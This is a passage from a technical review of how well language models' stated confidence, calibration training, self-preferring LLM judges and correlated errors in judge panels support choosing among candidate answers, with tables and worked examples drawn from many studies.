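| Vote weighted by confidence | 52.2% | 10 | 38.7% | 10 |
| Retry from scratch | 52.1% | 3.8 | 41.3% | 5.7 |
| Retry, avoiding earlier answers | 54.5% | 3.9 | 41.8% | 5.7 |
| Oracle selector | 70.3% | 10 | 68.6% | 10 |

Retrying from scratch did about as well as the weighted vote or better, with 43% to 62% fewer attempts. On the Chinese version of the benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 59.9% with a vote, 59.2% with retrying from scratch, and 54.3% with the version that avoids earlier answers. As with DeepConf, a plain vote that stops early could achieve some of this reduction in attempts. Ou and colleagues don't compare their method with the simplest alternative, making all ten attempts and returning the most confident answer.

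### Easy questions and good attempts

BrowseConf measures the link between confidence and accuracy across all questions together, so, as with the scores for chat replies, some of the link may only reflect which questions are easy. But the retry results are evidence that stated confidence also separates good attempts from bad ones at the same question. If confidence reflected only how easy the question was, the attempt at which the system stopped would be no better than any other attempt at that question, and retrying from scratch would be as accurate as answering once. But retrying was 18 points more accurate with gpt-oss-120b and 12 points more accurate with DeepSeek-V3.1. The rise from 9.3% to 24.6% on LoHoSearch supports the same conclusion.

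Confidence from token probabilities seems less suited to this task. In *Beyond Confidence*, Kook, So and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to copying. Agents copy names and phrases from the pages they have just read, and copied text gets a high probability because it is easy to predict, even if the page was irrelevant. On a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, the median attempt copied 93% of its content tokens. As copying increased, differences between attempts at the same question fell from 39% to 20% of the variation in DeepConf's scores, with the rest coming from differences between questions. Votes weighted by these scores therefore became almost the same as plain votes.

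Their alternative method weights each vote by the share of the answer's words that appear in the best-matching document the agent retrieved. With eight attempts per question, it matched or beat DeepConf in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 5.4 points. Each combination has at most 150 questions, so many of the leads are only one or two questions. A document can also contain the answer's words without supporting the answer. Kook and colleagues found that the useful signal came mainly from numbers and names, while common words contributed little.

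### A second agent to check the answer

Another option is to have a separate agent check each answer. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a BrowseComp question about a video game from 1992. The first game in its series appears in a famous record book, and the fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. Finding the game requires searching through a huge number of games, but a few searches can show whether a proposed game fits each clue. The model GLM-4.5 used about 75 tool calls to find an answer to a BrowseComp question and 18 to check one.

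The checking agent is the same model with the same search tools, but it is instructed to test a proposed answer and state its confidence that the answer is correct. On 100 BrowseComp questions, GLM-4.5 with a majority vote got 35.7% (the paper gives the number of attempts as 16 in one sentence and eight in another). Making more attempts raised accuracy to 40.8% and took about 560 extra tool calls. Checking the existing answers and weighting the votes by the checker's confidence raised it to 45% and took about 100 extra calls. With K2, 77 calls for checking raised accuracy from 10% to 18%, while about 370 calls for further attempts raised it only to 15.2%.

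Checking saves little when an answer is as easy to find as to check. On GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, K2 used 6.2 calls to find an answer and 5.8 to check it. Zeng and colleagues mainly compare the checker with majority voting, so the results don't show how much it adds beyond the confidence that the searching agents could have stated without extra calls.

An agent can also check its own answer before committing to it. On LoHoSearch, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best when it cleared its context and started over whenever the context was nearly full. Adding a check that the answer met every condition in the question raised its accuracy from 12.4% to 16.8%. This check is less conclusive when several answers could meet the conditions. For 29.2% of LoHoSearch's questions, human annotators found no alternative to the reference answer but couldn't rule one out.

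### Agents that speak in order of confidence

In some systems, several agents discuss a problem and the most confident one speaks next, so stated confidence determines which answer the others read. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Argonne National Laboratory, examines one such system. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b worked on 4,181 olympiad-style mathematics problems. Before each turn, every agent privately gave an answer and a confidence score. The agent with the highest score then wrote a message that all of them could read.

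Across 23,391 private answers, stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.72. Confidence averaged 79%, but 52% of the answers were correct. Yet picking the most confident agent gave a correct answer in 49.7% of turns, hardly better than picking an agent at random (49.0%). A majority vote got 49.6% and an oracle selector 54.9%.

One reason is that only 1,184 of 11,122 turns offered both a correct and an incorrect answer to choose between. The agents were all copies of one model running at temperature zero. Another reason is that the AUROC pools all problems and turns. When Jiang and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers within the same turn, confidence was only slightly better than chance at identifying the correct one, scoring 0.57 where 0.5 means no signal. In a third of these comparisons, the two answers had equal confidence.

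They also trained a small model to predict whether an answer was correct. Its AUROC was 0.81, well above that of stated confidence, but its picks were correct in 49.9% of turns, practically the same as before. The model relied most on how many rounds the discussion had lasted. The number of rounds helps predict whether an answer is right, but it is the same for all three agents in a turn, so it can't help choose among them.

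The researchers repeated the test with the model Gemma 4 31B and with multiple-choice biology questions. The last two columns show how often the chosen answer was correct.

| Model and task | Average confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Most confident | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, mathematics | 79.0% | 51.8% | 0.721 | 49.7% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, biology | 72.9% | 59.3% | 0.637 | 53.2% | 56.9% |
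| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 87.9% | 49.1% | 0.537 | 39.9% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, mathematics | 83.9% | 49.1% | 0.440 | 36.2% | 47.4% |

With Gemma, picking the most confident agent did 5.6 points worse than picking at random in biology and 11.2 points worse in mathematics. The mathematics result is consistent with an AUROC below 0.5, which means wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. In both biology settings, the most confident agent was a worse choice than a random one even though the AUROC was above 0.5. The paper gives no margins of error for these comparisons, but they are still a strong reason to test a selector against random choice on the actual task.

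### Isotonic recalibration

If a model says 79% on average and is right 52% of the time, one can correct its numbers afterwards. Isotonic regression does this by replacing each confidence value with the accuracy observed at that value, under the rule that a higher stated confidence may never get a lower corrected one. If two neighbouring values break the rule, the method merges them and gives both their joint accuracy. Suppose a model has given 100 answers at each of four confidence levels:

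| Stated confidence | Answers that were correct | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 45% | 40% |
| 80% | 35% | 40% |
| 90% | 70% | 70% |

Answers at 70% confidence were right more often than answers at 80%, so the correction changes both levels to 40%, the accuracy of their 200 answers together. On these 400 answers, it lowers ECE from 0.325 to zero. AUROC rises only from 0.68 to 0.69, because the two misordered levels are now tied. A selector gains almost nothing, since it still picks an answer at 90% over one at 60% and now has to choose at random between answers at 70% and 80%.

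Jiang and colleagues fitted the correction on half of the mathematics problems and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. ECE fell from 0.278 to 0.008, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.721 to 0.720. The corrected ECE depends on how one divides the scores into bins, and it was 0.028 to 0.047 with bins of equal size. The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, improved from 0.302 to 0.208. Reporting 52% confidence for every answer would have scored about 0.250, which is better than the original confidence values but worse than the corrected ones.

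For Gemma on mathematics, the correction worked even better by the usual measure, ECE, which fell from 0.443 to 0.001, but AUROC was still only 0.530. If higher stated confidence doesn't go with higher accuracy, a correction that must preserve the order of the scores can do little except move nearly all of them towards the average accuracy. The corrected scores are then close to those of the flat scorer from the first section.

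Correct probabilities do help a system decide when to trust or withhold an answer. If the system accepted every gpt-oss answer with a stated confidence of at least 70%, it would keep 75% of the answers, and 59% of those would be right. With corrected scores, the same threshold keeps 14% of the answers, and 91% of those are right. A much stricter threshold on the original scores would select nearly the same answers, and the correction shows where to set it.

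### When the chosen agent changes its answer

An agent that wins the turn can still change its answer. In the mathematics discussions with gpt-oss-120b, the chosen agent's public message gave a different answer from its private one in 20.4% of the 9,436 cases where both were readable. Of these changes, 17.4% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 25.7% turned a right answer into a wrong one. Most of the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. Overall, the changes lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

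In 62.4% of the changes, the new answer was one that nobody had given publicly before, so most changes were not concessions to the other agents. Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents change their answers because the public message leaves room to work through the problem again, while the private request allows only an answer and a score in a fixed format.

In the other three settings, public answers were 0.9 to 12.2 points more accurate than private ones, so forcing agents to keep their first answers could lower accuracy. But the confidence score applies only to the private answer. A system that shows that score next to the public answer can attach high confidence to an answer that no agent has scored.

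### Do models act on their confidence?

A model's stated confidence would deserve more trust if the model acted in line with it. Two papers from 2026 tested whether models do this by letting them decline to answer, and their results at first seem to conflict.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded each model's confidence, measured as the probability it gave to its chosen option, then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer them all. It abstained more often when its earlier confidence was lower, and about half the time when it was 77%. Confidence predicted abstention far better than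 question difficulty did.

To test for cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B while it was answering. They averaged its activity over 25 questions where its best option was far ahead of abstaining, then subtracted its average over 25 where that option was only slightly ahead. Adding this difference during new questions lowered abstention to 7.0%, while subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. The difference may partly encode a tendency to choose the fifth option, abstaining, because the two groups of questions differed in how attractive that option was. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real options, but such a shift is nearly the same as abstaining less. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that researchers can control abstention than that confidence controls it.

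For all four models, confidence stated in words also helped predict which questions the model would skip, even after accounting for the probabilities. But it was worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The contrary evidence comes from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. They told ten models that a right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer cost λ points. A model with confidence c gains on average by answering if c − (1 − c)λ is above zero, so it should answer only if

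$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 10 the threshold is 91%, and with a penalty of 100 it is 99%. The models hardly reacted to the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that they mostly got wrong, they kept answering almost everything, however high the penalty was. Telling them explicitly to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

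A program that applied the rule to the models' own stated confidence did much better. For penalties of 10 or more, it raised GPT-5 mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But the averages for all ten models were still below zero, the score of a model that never answers, because their stated confidence was so inflated.

The different prompts explain much of the apparent conflict. Kumaran and colleagues warned the models that some questions might have no correct option and told them it was better to be safe than sorry. Wang and colleagues stated the stakes and left the models to work out what they implied. A model can become more likely to abstain as its confidence falls and still fail to adjust its threshold when the stakes change. Even when Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain below a given confidence, it was too cautious. With a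 threshold of 46%, it still abstained half the time when its confidence was 80%. It is therefore safer to recalibrate the confidence score and have a program compare it with the threshold than to leave the decision to the model.

### Overconfidence in reasoning models

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 and found that they often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, even after reasoning at length. Their calibration looked good on easy benchmarks and poor on hard ones. A model that reported high confidence on every question would show the same pattern, because its confidence would roughly match its accuracy only where it usually succeeds.

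More reasoning improved calibration where it also improved accuracy substantially. On GPQA, going from low to high reasoning effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, whose questions ask for obscure facts, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose by much more, as the models became more confident in their wrong answers. When a model doesn't know a fact, longer reasoning can't supply it but can produce more arguments for a wrong guess.

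Having a model review its reasoning in a new session sometimes improved calibration. In one example, a model was asked when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a piece from Richard Serra. It inferred 1961 from rough biographical dates and gave 75% confidence, but the correct year is 1969. In a new session, the model was told to look for flaws in its earlier reasoning. It found that the reasoning relied on guesses and lowered its confidence to 20%. Such reviews improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's worse. Asking for flaws worked better than a neutral request to reconsider. These are old models, but the large calibration errors on LoHoSearch suggest that overconfidence on hard questions is still common.

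### Training for calibration

Training can also lower a model's stated confidence directly. One common method is reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on both the answer and the confidence. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, and the same answer given with 20% confidence scores −0.04. A model's average score is highest when its stated confidence matches its actual chance of being right.

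Calibrating a model is difficult because it can only learn from confidence values that it tries, according to Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The three models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many answers were wrong. The paper proves that the learning signal for a value is proportional to how often the model uses it, so a model that almost never says 20% learns very slowly to say it. The model can still lower its ECE by moving between a few high values until its average confidence is about equal to its accuracy, but this doesn't teach it to tell right answers from wrong ones.

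Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of fine-tuning on examples before the reinforcement learning. For each training question, the model writes 50 answers. Each answer then gets a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and the answer's own result:

$$c^* = 0.5\,q + 0.5\,z$$

If 20 of the 50 answers are right, q is 0.4. Right answers get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2. The average target is still 0.4, but the model also learns that some answers to the same question deserve more confidence than others. The training set has the same number of examples for each target value, so low values are no longer rare. The model learns only the confidence from wrong answers, so that it doesn't learn to imitate their faulty reasoning.

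The table shows results for Qwen3-8B trained only on mathematics. The general benchmarks test reading, factual knowledge and reasoning. RLCR uses the reward above, and C3RL is another reinforcement learning method that rewards both accuracy and calibration.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
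| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| C3RL only | 0.281 | 0.684 | 0.480 | 0.622 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT on its own nearly halved ECE on the general benchmarks but lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. A plausible reason is that the model learned to be less confident everywhere, while the signs of a mistake it learned from mathematics didn't carry over to other subjects. C3RL shows the same trade-off on mathematics.

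The trade-off is avoidable, since RLCR alone improved both measures on both kinds of benchmark. Starting from CalibSFT improved both measures further for each of the five reinforcement learning methods Wang and colleagues tested, without lowering average accuracy. However, C3RL with CalibSFT still had a lower AUROC on general questions (0.630) than the untrained model.

These AUROCs are again calculated across answers to many different questions, and half of each training target is the question's success rate, so the model may have learned mostly to recognise hard questions. A test on several attempts at the same question is needed to show whether the training also makes the most confident attempt a better choice.

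## When the judge shares the candidates' errors: self-preference and judge panels

A model that answers a question wrongly will often accept the same wrong answer when it acts as the judge, because the same learned error affects both its answer and its judgment. Using a different model as the judge, or a panel of several, helps only if the judges make different mistakes from the candidates and from one another.

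Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than other judges rate them. It can mislead a selector when the candidates come from several models and the judge is one of them. If the judge wrote all the candidates, a general preference for its own work raises all their scores equally and doesn't change the choice, but an error it shares with only some of the candidates does.

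### Eight models judge one another's medical answers

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) measured self-preference on 620 questions from practising US physicians. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answered every question. Each model then judged all eight answers together, in random order and without model names. It scored them from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and also ranked them. The ranking did not have to follow the scores.

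Ansari and colleagues used three measures of bias:

- Rank bias is the average rank an answer gets from the other seven judges minus the rank its own model gives it. It is positive if the model places its own answer closer to first.
- Score bias is the average score a model gives its own answer minus the average score from the other judges.
- The own-answer win rate is the share of competing answers that a model ranks below its own.

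If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the rank bias is 3 and the win rate is six out of seven, or 86%.

| Judge | Average rank of its answers, all judges | Rank bias | Score bias | Own-answer win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
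| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. This gap exists partly because the other judges also move their own answers up, which pushes the other answers down. If the judges would otherwise agree on average, this effect accounts for an eighth of the gap, and a judge moves its own answer up by about 1.07 positions.

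### Why the three measures disagree

A judge's win rate for its own answers depends on both its bias and the quality of those answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above nearly all competitors, but the other judges also ranked them best. Qwen 3.8 27B seldom ranked its own answers above others, but it still ranked them higher than the other judges did, which suggests a bias that the win rate doesn't show.

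Score bias depends on how strictly a judge marks. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did but still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers, so it probably marked those even more strictly.

Ansari and colleagues rely most on rank bias because it avoids both problems, but it is limited by how highly the other judges already rank a model's answers. The table implies that they placed Opus 5's answers second on average, so Opus 5 could move them up by only about one position, and it moved them by 0.97. They placed GPT-5.6 Sol's answers at about 4.7, so Sol could move its own up by about 3.7 positions. The figures therefore don't show that Opus 5 is less biased than Sol.

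The bias did not depend on the scoring criteria or on knowing which model wrote each answer. Without the criteria, average rank bias was 1.26 on a sample of 100 questions. When Ansari and colleagues added the models' names to the answers for 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. It was smaller in 200 simulated consultations between a model and a patient, at 0.53 to 0.62, with no clear trend as the conversations got longer.

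One explanation that fits these results is that a model applies the same medical judgments and standards for a good answer when it writes and when it judges. If Sol favors a certain drug as the first treatment, it will recommend that drug in its own answers and, as a judge, give higher ranks to answers that recommend it. Rank bias counts this as self-preference even if that drug is the best first treatment. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is not yet clear how often the judges' preferences for their own answers were justified.

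### Separating bias from a better answer

One way to account for answer quality when measuring self-preference is to ask judges that wrote neither answer. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the combined verdict of three such models as the reference. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B, it preferred its own 52.3% of the time. The reference judges chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by this measure Qwen underrated itself. Comparing Qwen's verdicts only with Llama's would have suggested a slight bias in Qwen's own favor, because Llama chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time on the same pairs. The reference is imperfect, since it agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 pairs.

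Questions with known answers provide a firmer test of whether a model's preference for its own answers is justified. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used such questions in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* to argue that stronger models favour their own answers mostly because those answers are better. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. On questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct, the models that answered most accurately also tended to be the most accurate judges. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own solution to a mathematics problem, that solution was the correct one 96.57% of the time.

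However, when its own solution was wrong, Qwen2.5-72B still chose it 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another on 100 questions, exactly one of the two is correct each time, and the judge's own answer is correct on 95. If it chooses its own answer on all 95 and on four of the other five, it is right 96% of the times it chooses its own answer, even though it still chose that answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The judge is accurate but adds little to a selector, because always returning its own answer would be right on 95 questions and judging raises this only to 96.

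Chen and colleagues also found that stronger models were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong. *Beyond the Surface* reports a bias of 41.7 points for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and only 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. These results seem to conflict, but the bias measure in *Beyond the Surface* covers all comparisons, including the many in which a strong model's answer is better.

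### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

A judge that chooses its own wrong answer may simply be bad at judging that question. The questions a model gets wrong are often ones it doesn't understand, so it might choose a wrong answer no matter which model wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted as self-preference only the difference between two probabilities:

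$$P(\text{judge picks its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{judge picks another model's wrong answer})$$

The competing answer is the same in both comparisons. On 20 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-72B got wrong, the first probability averaged 54% and the second 34%, a self-preference of 20 percentage points. Most other effects shrank much more. In reruns of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Some judges preferred other models' wrong answers to their own.

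For a selector, the control changes the explanation more than the outcome, since the system returns a wrong answer either way, but the explanation affects the remedy. Giving a judge only other models' answers will help if it favours its own writing, but a judge that holds a false belief will still favour other models' answers that share the belief. Ansari and colleagues changed the judge while keeping the answer fixed, so their medical results can't separate these two causes.

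Another approach is to compare answers of equal quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 other models to 100 prompts, and paired answers whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They then measured how often each model chose its own answer whichever order the pair was shown in, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three showed no significant bias either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most, choosing them 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured its own most, choosing them 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%.

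Self-preference is therefore not universal by this measure, although the "equal quality" label is rough. The two scoring models differed by more than 0.25 points on about half of the answers, so many pairs labeled equal probably weren't. On difficult cases, the labels matched human groupings 79.8% of the time.

### What reduces self-preference

Hiding which model wrote each answer is not enough to prevent self-preference, since the medical judges favoured their own answers without seeing any names. Having judges reason before their verdict has given mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning made models less likely to choose their own wrong answers, and that models trained for long reasoning were the least likely to do so. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, reasoning helped some judges but increased self-preference in Qwen models and on general-knowledge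 questions. Reasoning may mostly help a judge notice errors, whoever made them.

Removing differences in style also reduced bias. In *Beyond the Surface*, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same lively style before the judge saw them. The bias of the base Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of the 70B version fell from 3.3 to 1.4. But each rewrite requires another model call and could change the content of an answer.

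Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average among the strongly biased models. They describe the baseline as scoring each answer on its own, so some of the improvement may come from comparing answers directly.

The simplest precaution on a panel is to ignore each judge's verdict on its own answer. In the medical study, this would move Sol from fourth to fifth place, behind Claude Sonnet 5, and leave the other models in the same order. With seven other judges, one model's preference for itself has limited influence, but a panel protects less against mistakes that most of its members share.

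### Nine judges worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a panel provides. The nine judges were models from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They read 1,000 pairs of statements from MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, and decided whether the first statement implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

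Each of the nine judges was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. All nine were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. If they had erred independently at these rates, all nine would have been right on about 29 pairs and all nine wrong on practically none.

One can convert this overlap into a number of effective votes. Let each judge's error be 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose each error has variance v and every two judges' errors have correlation r. The variance of the average error of K judges is then

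$$\frac{1}{K^2}\bigl[Kv + K(K-1)rv\bigr] = \frac{v}{K}\bigl[1+(K-1)r\bigr]$$

The first term inside the brackets is the judges' own variances, and the second is the covariances of all the pairs. For n independent judges the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives

$$n = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)r}$$

With nine judges and r = 0.391, this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128, or about 2.18.

| Judges, with r = 0.391 | Effective votes |
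|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| Unlimited | 2.56 |

As the number of judges grows, n approaches 1/r, so adding more judges with the same correlation would never make the panel equivalent to three independent judges.

Kohli's measure is this formula from survey statistics, with r as the average correlation over the 36 pairs of judges. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but their average is enough when the judges have similar error rates, as these do. Kohli also calculated the number from the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix and got 2.16. That eigenvalue reflects how strongly the judges' errors follow a common pattern.

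The number of effective votes measures how much averaging reduces random error, not how accurate the panel's majority vote is. In Kohli's results on four datasets, the panel had the fewest effective votes on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two replies, but it was also most accurate there.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's vote | Best single judge | Predicted vote if errors were independent |
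|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel never clearly beat its best member, although finding out which member is best requires labelled examples. The panel's vote on MNLI was still more reliable when all nine judges agreed (wrong 9.1% of the time) than when they disagreed (wrong 36.9% of the time). But independent judges would be unanimously wrong only about 0.02% of the time, so unanimity is much weaker evidence than it appears.

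Some of the correlation could come from ambiguous pairs on which people also disagree. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation fell to 0.06, so this ambiguity explains only a small part of it. Even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. The shuffling test doesn't account for any pairs that are easy for people but hard for all the models.

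### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Correlated errors harm a vote most when the models choose the same wrong answer, because different wrong answers split the vote. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random errors |
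|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Comparing models' errors with random errors is a low standard, because people would also find some wrong options more tempting than others, so the differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they shared a developer or an architecture, or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more, even after accounting for these factors. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models, while sharing a developer added only 2.2 points.

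Kim and colleagues had a strong model grade other models by comparing their answers with its own. The judge overrated most weaker models because it marked answers correct when both models had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models because it couldn't give them credit on questions it had got wrong.

### A vote of 15 models on Colombian law

When models share mistakes, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models were wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

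Majority voting was much more accurate than picking one of the 15 models at random, which would give an average accuracy of only about 75%. Manrique and colleagues nevertheless conclude that voting does not help. The vote was less accurate than the four best models because the 11 weaker ones could outvote them. A team that knew which models were best would do better to use one of them, but a team without labelled questions to identify them might reasonably prefer the vote.

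The 98.4% is also less impressive than it looks. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on

$$1 - 0.75^{15} \approx 98.7\%$$

of the questions. Coverage this high is therefore poor evidence that the models together knew nearly all the answers, or that a better selector could have found them.

### Mixing developers and weighting judges

Judges from different developers still make correlated errors. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.39 for judges from different developers and 0.44 for judges from the same one. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven developers lowered the number of effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93. Manrique and colleagues likewise found that Claude Opus 4.5's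 answers resembled Gemini 3.1 Pro's more than they resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

Lower correlation may also reduce shared errors only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two judges both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation r, it is

$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

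Suppose each of two judges accepts 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is r = 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering each judge's error rate to 15% at the original correlation reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate judge can therefore be a better addition than one whose errors are less correlated with the other judge's.

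Their experiments with 15 open models had a similar result. They used simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, partly because some less accurate models appeared only in the mixed pairs.

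Giving better judges more weight also had little effect on Kohli's panel. Weighting by accuracy raised the MNLI result from 72.0% to 72.2%. Across the four datasets, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. No weighting method could realistically reach the predicted accuracy, but the gains were also small in absolute terms.

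Having the judges reason or debate can make their errors more alike. When Kohli asked judges to reason step by step on MNLI, the average correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models that judged solutions with access to the reference answer. Voting among three judges improved on the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points, and letting judges criticise one another's verdicts lowered accuracy in every set-up tested.

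### Finding shared errors through contradictions

Asking two judges about both a claim and its opposite sometimes reveals a shared error that comparing their verdicts on the claim alone would miss. Gorbett and colleagues pair claims so that exactly one in each pair is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two judges each accept both claims, they must have made the same error, and a program can detect this without knowing which claim is true.

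Suppose two judges assess 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the check detects six shared errors. It misses the other four because at least one judge rejects the true claim. If both reject it, the check can't distinguish their verdicts from correct ones. The rate of double contradictions, here 6%, is therefore a minimum for the rate of shared errors.

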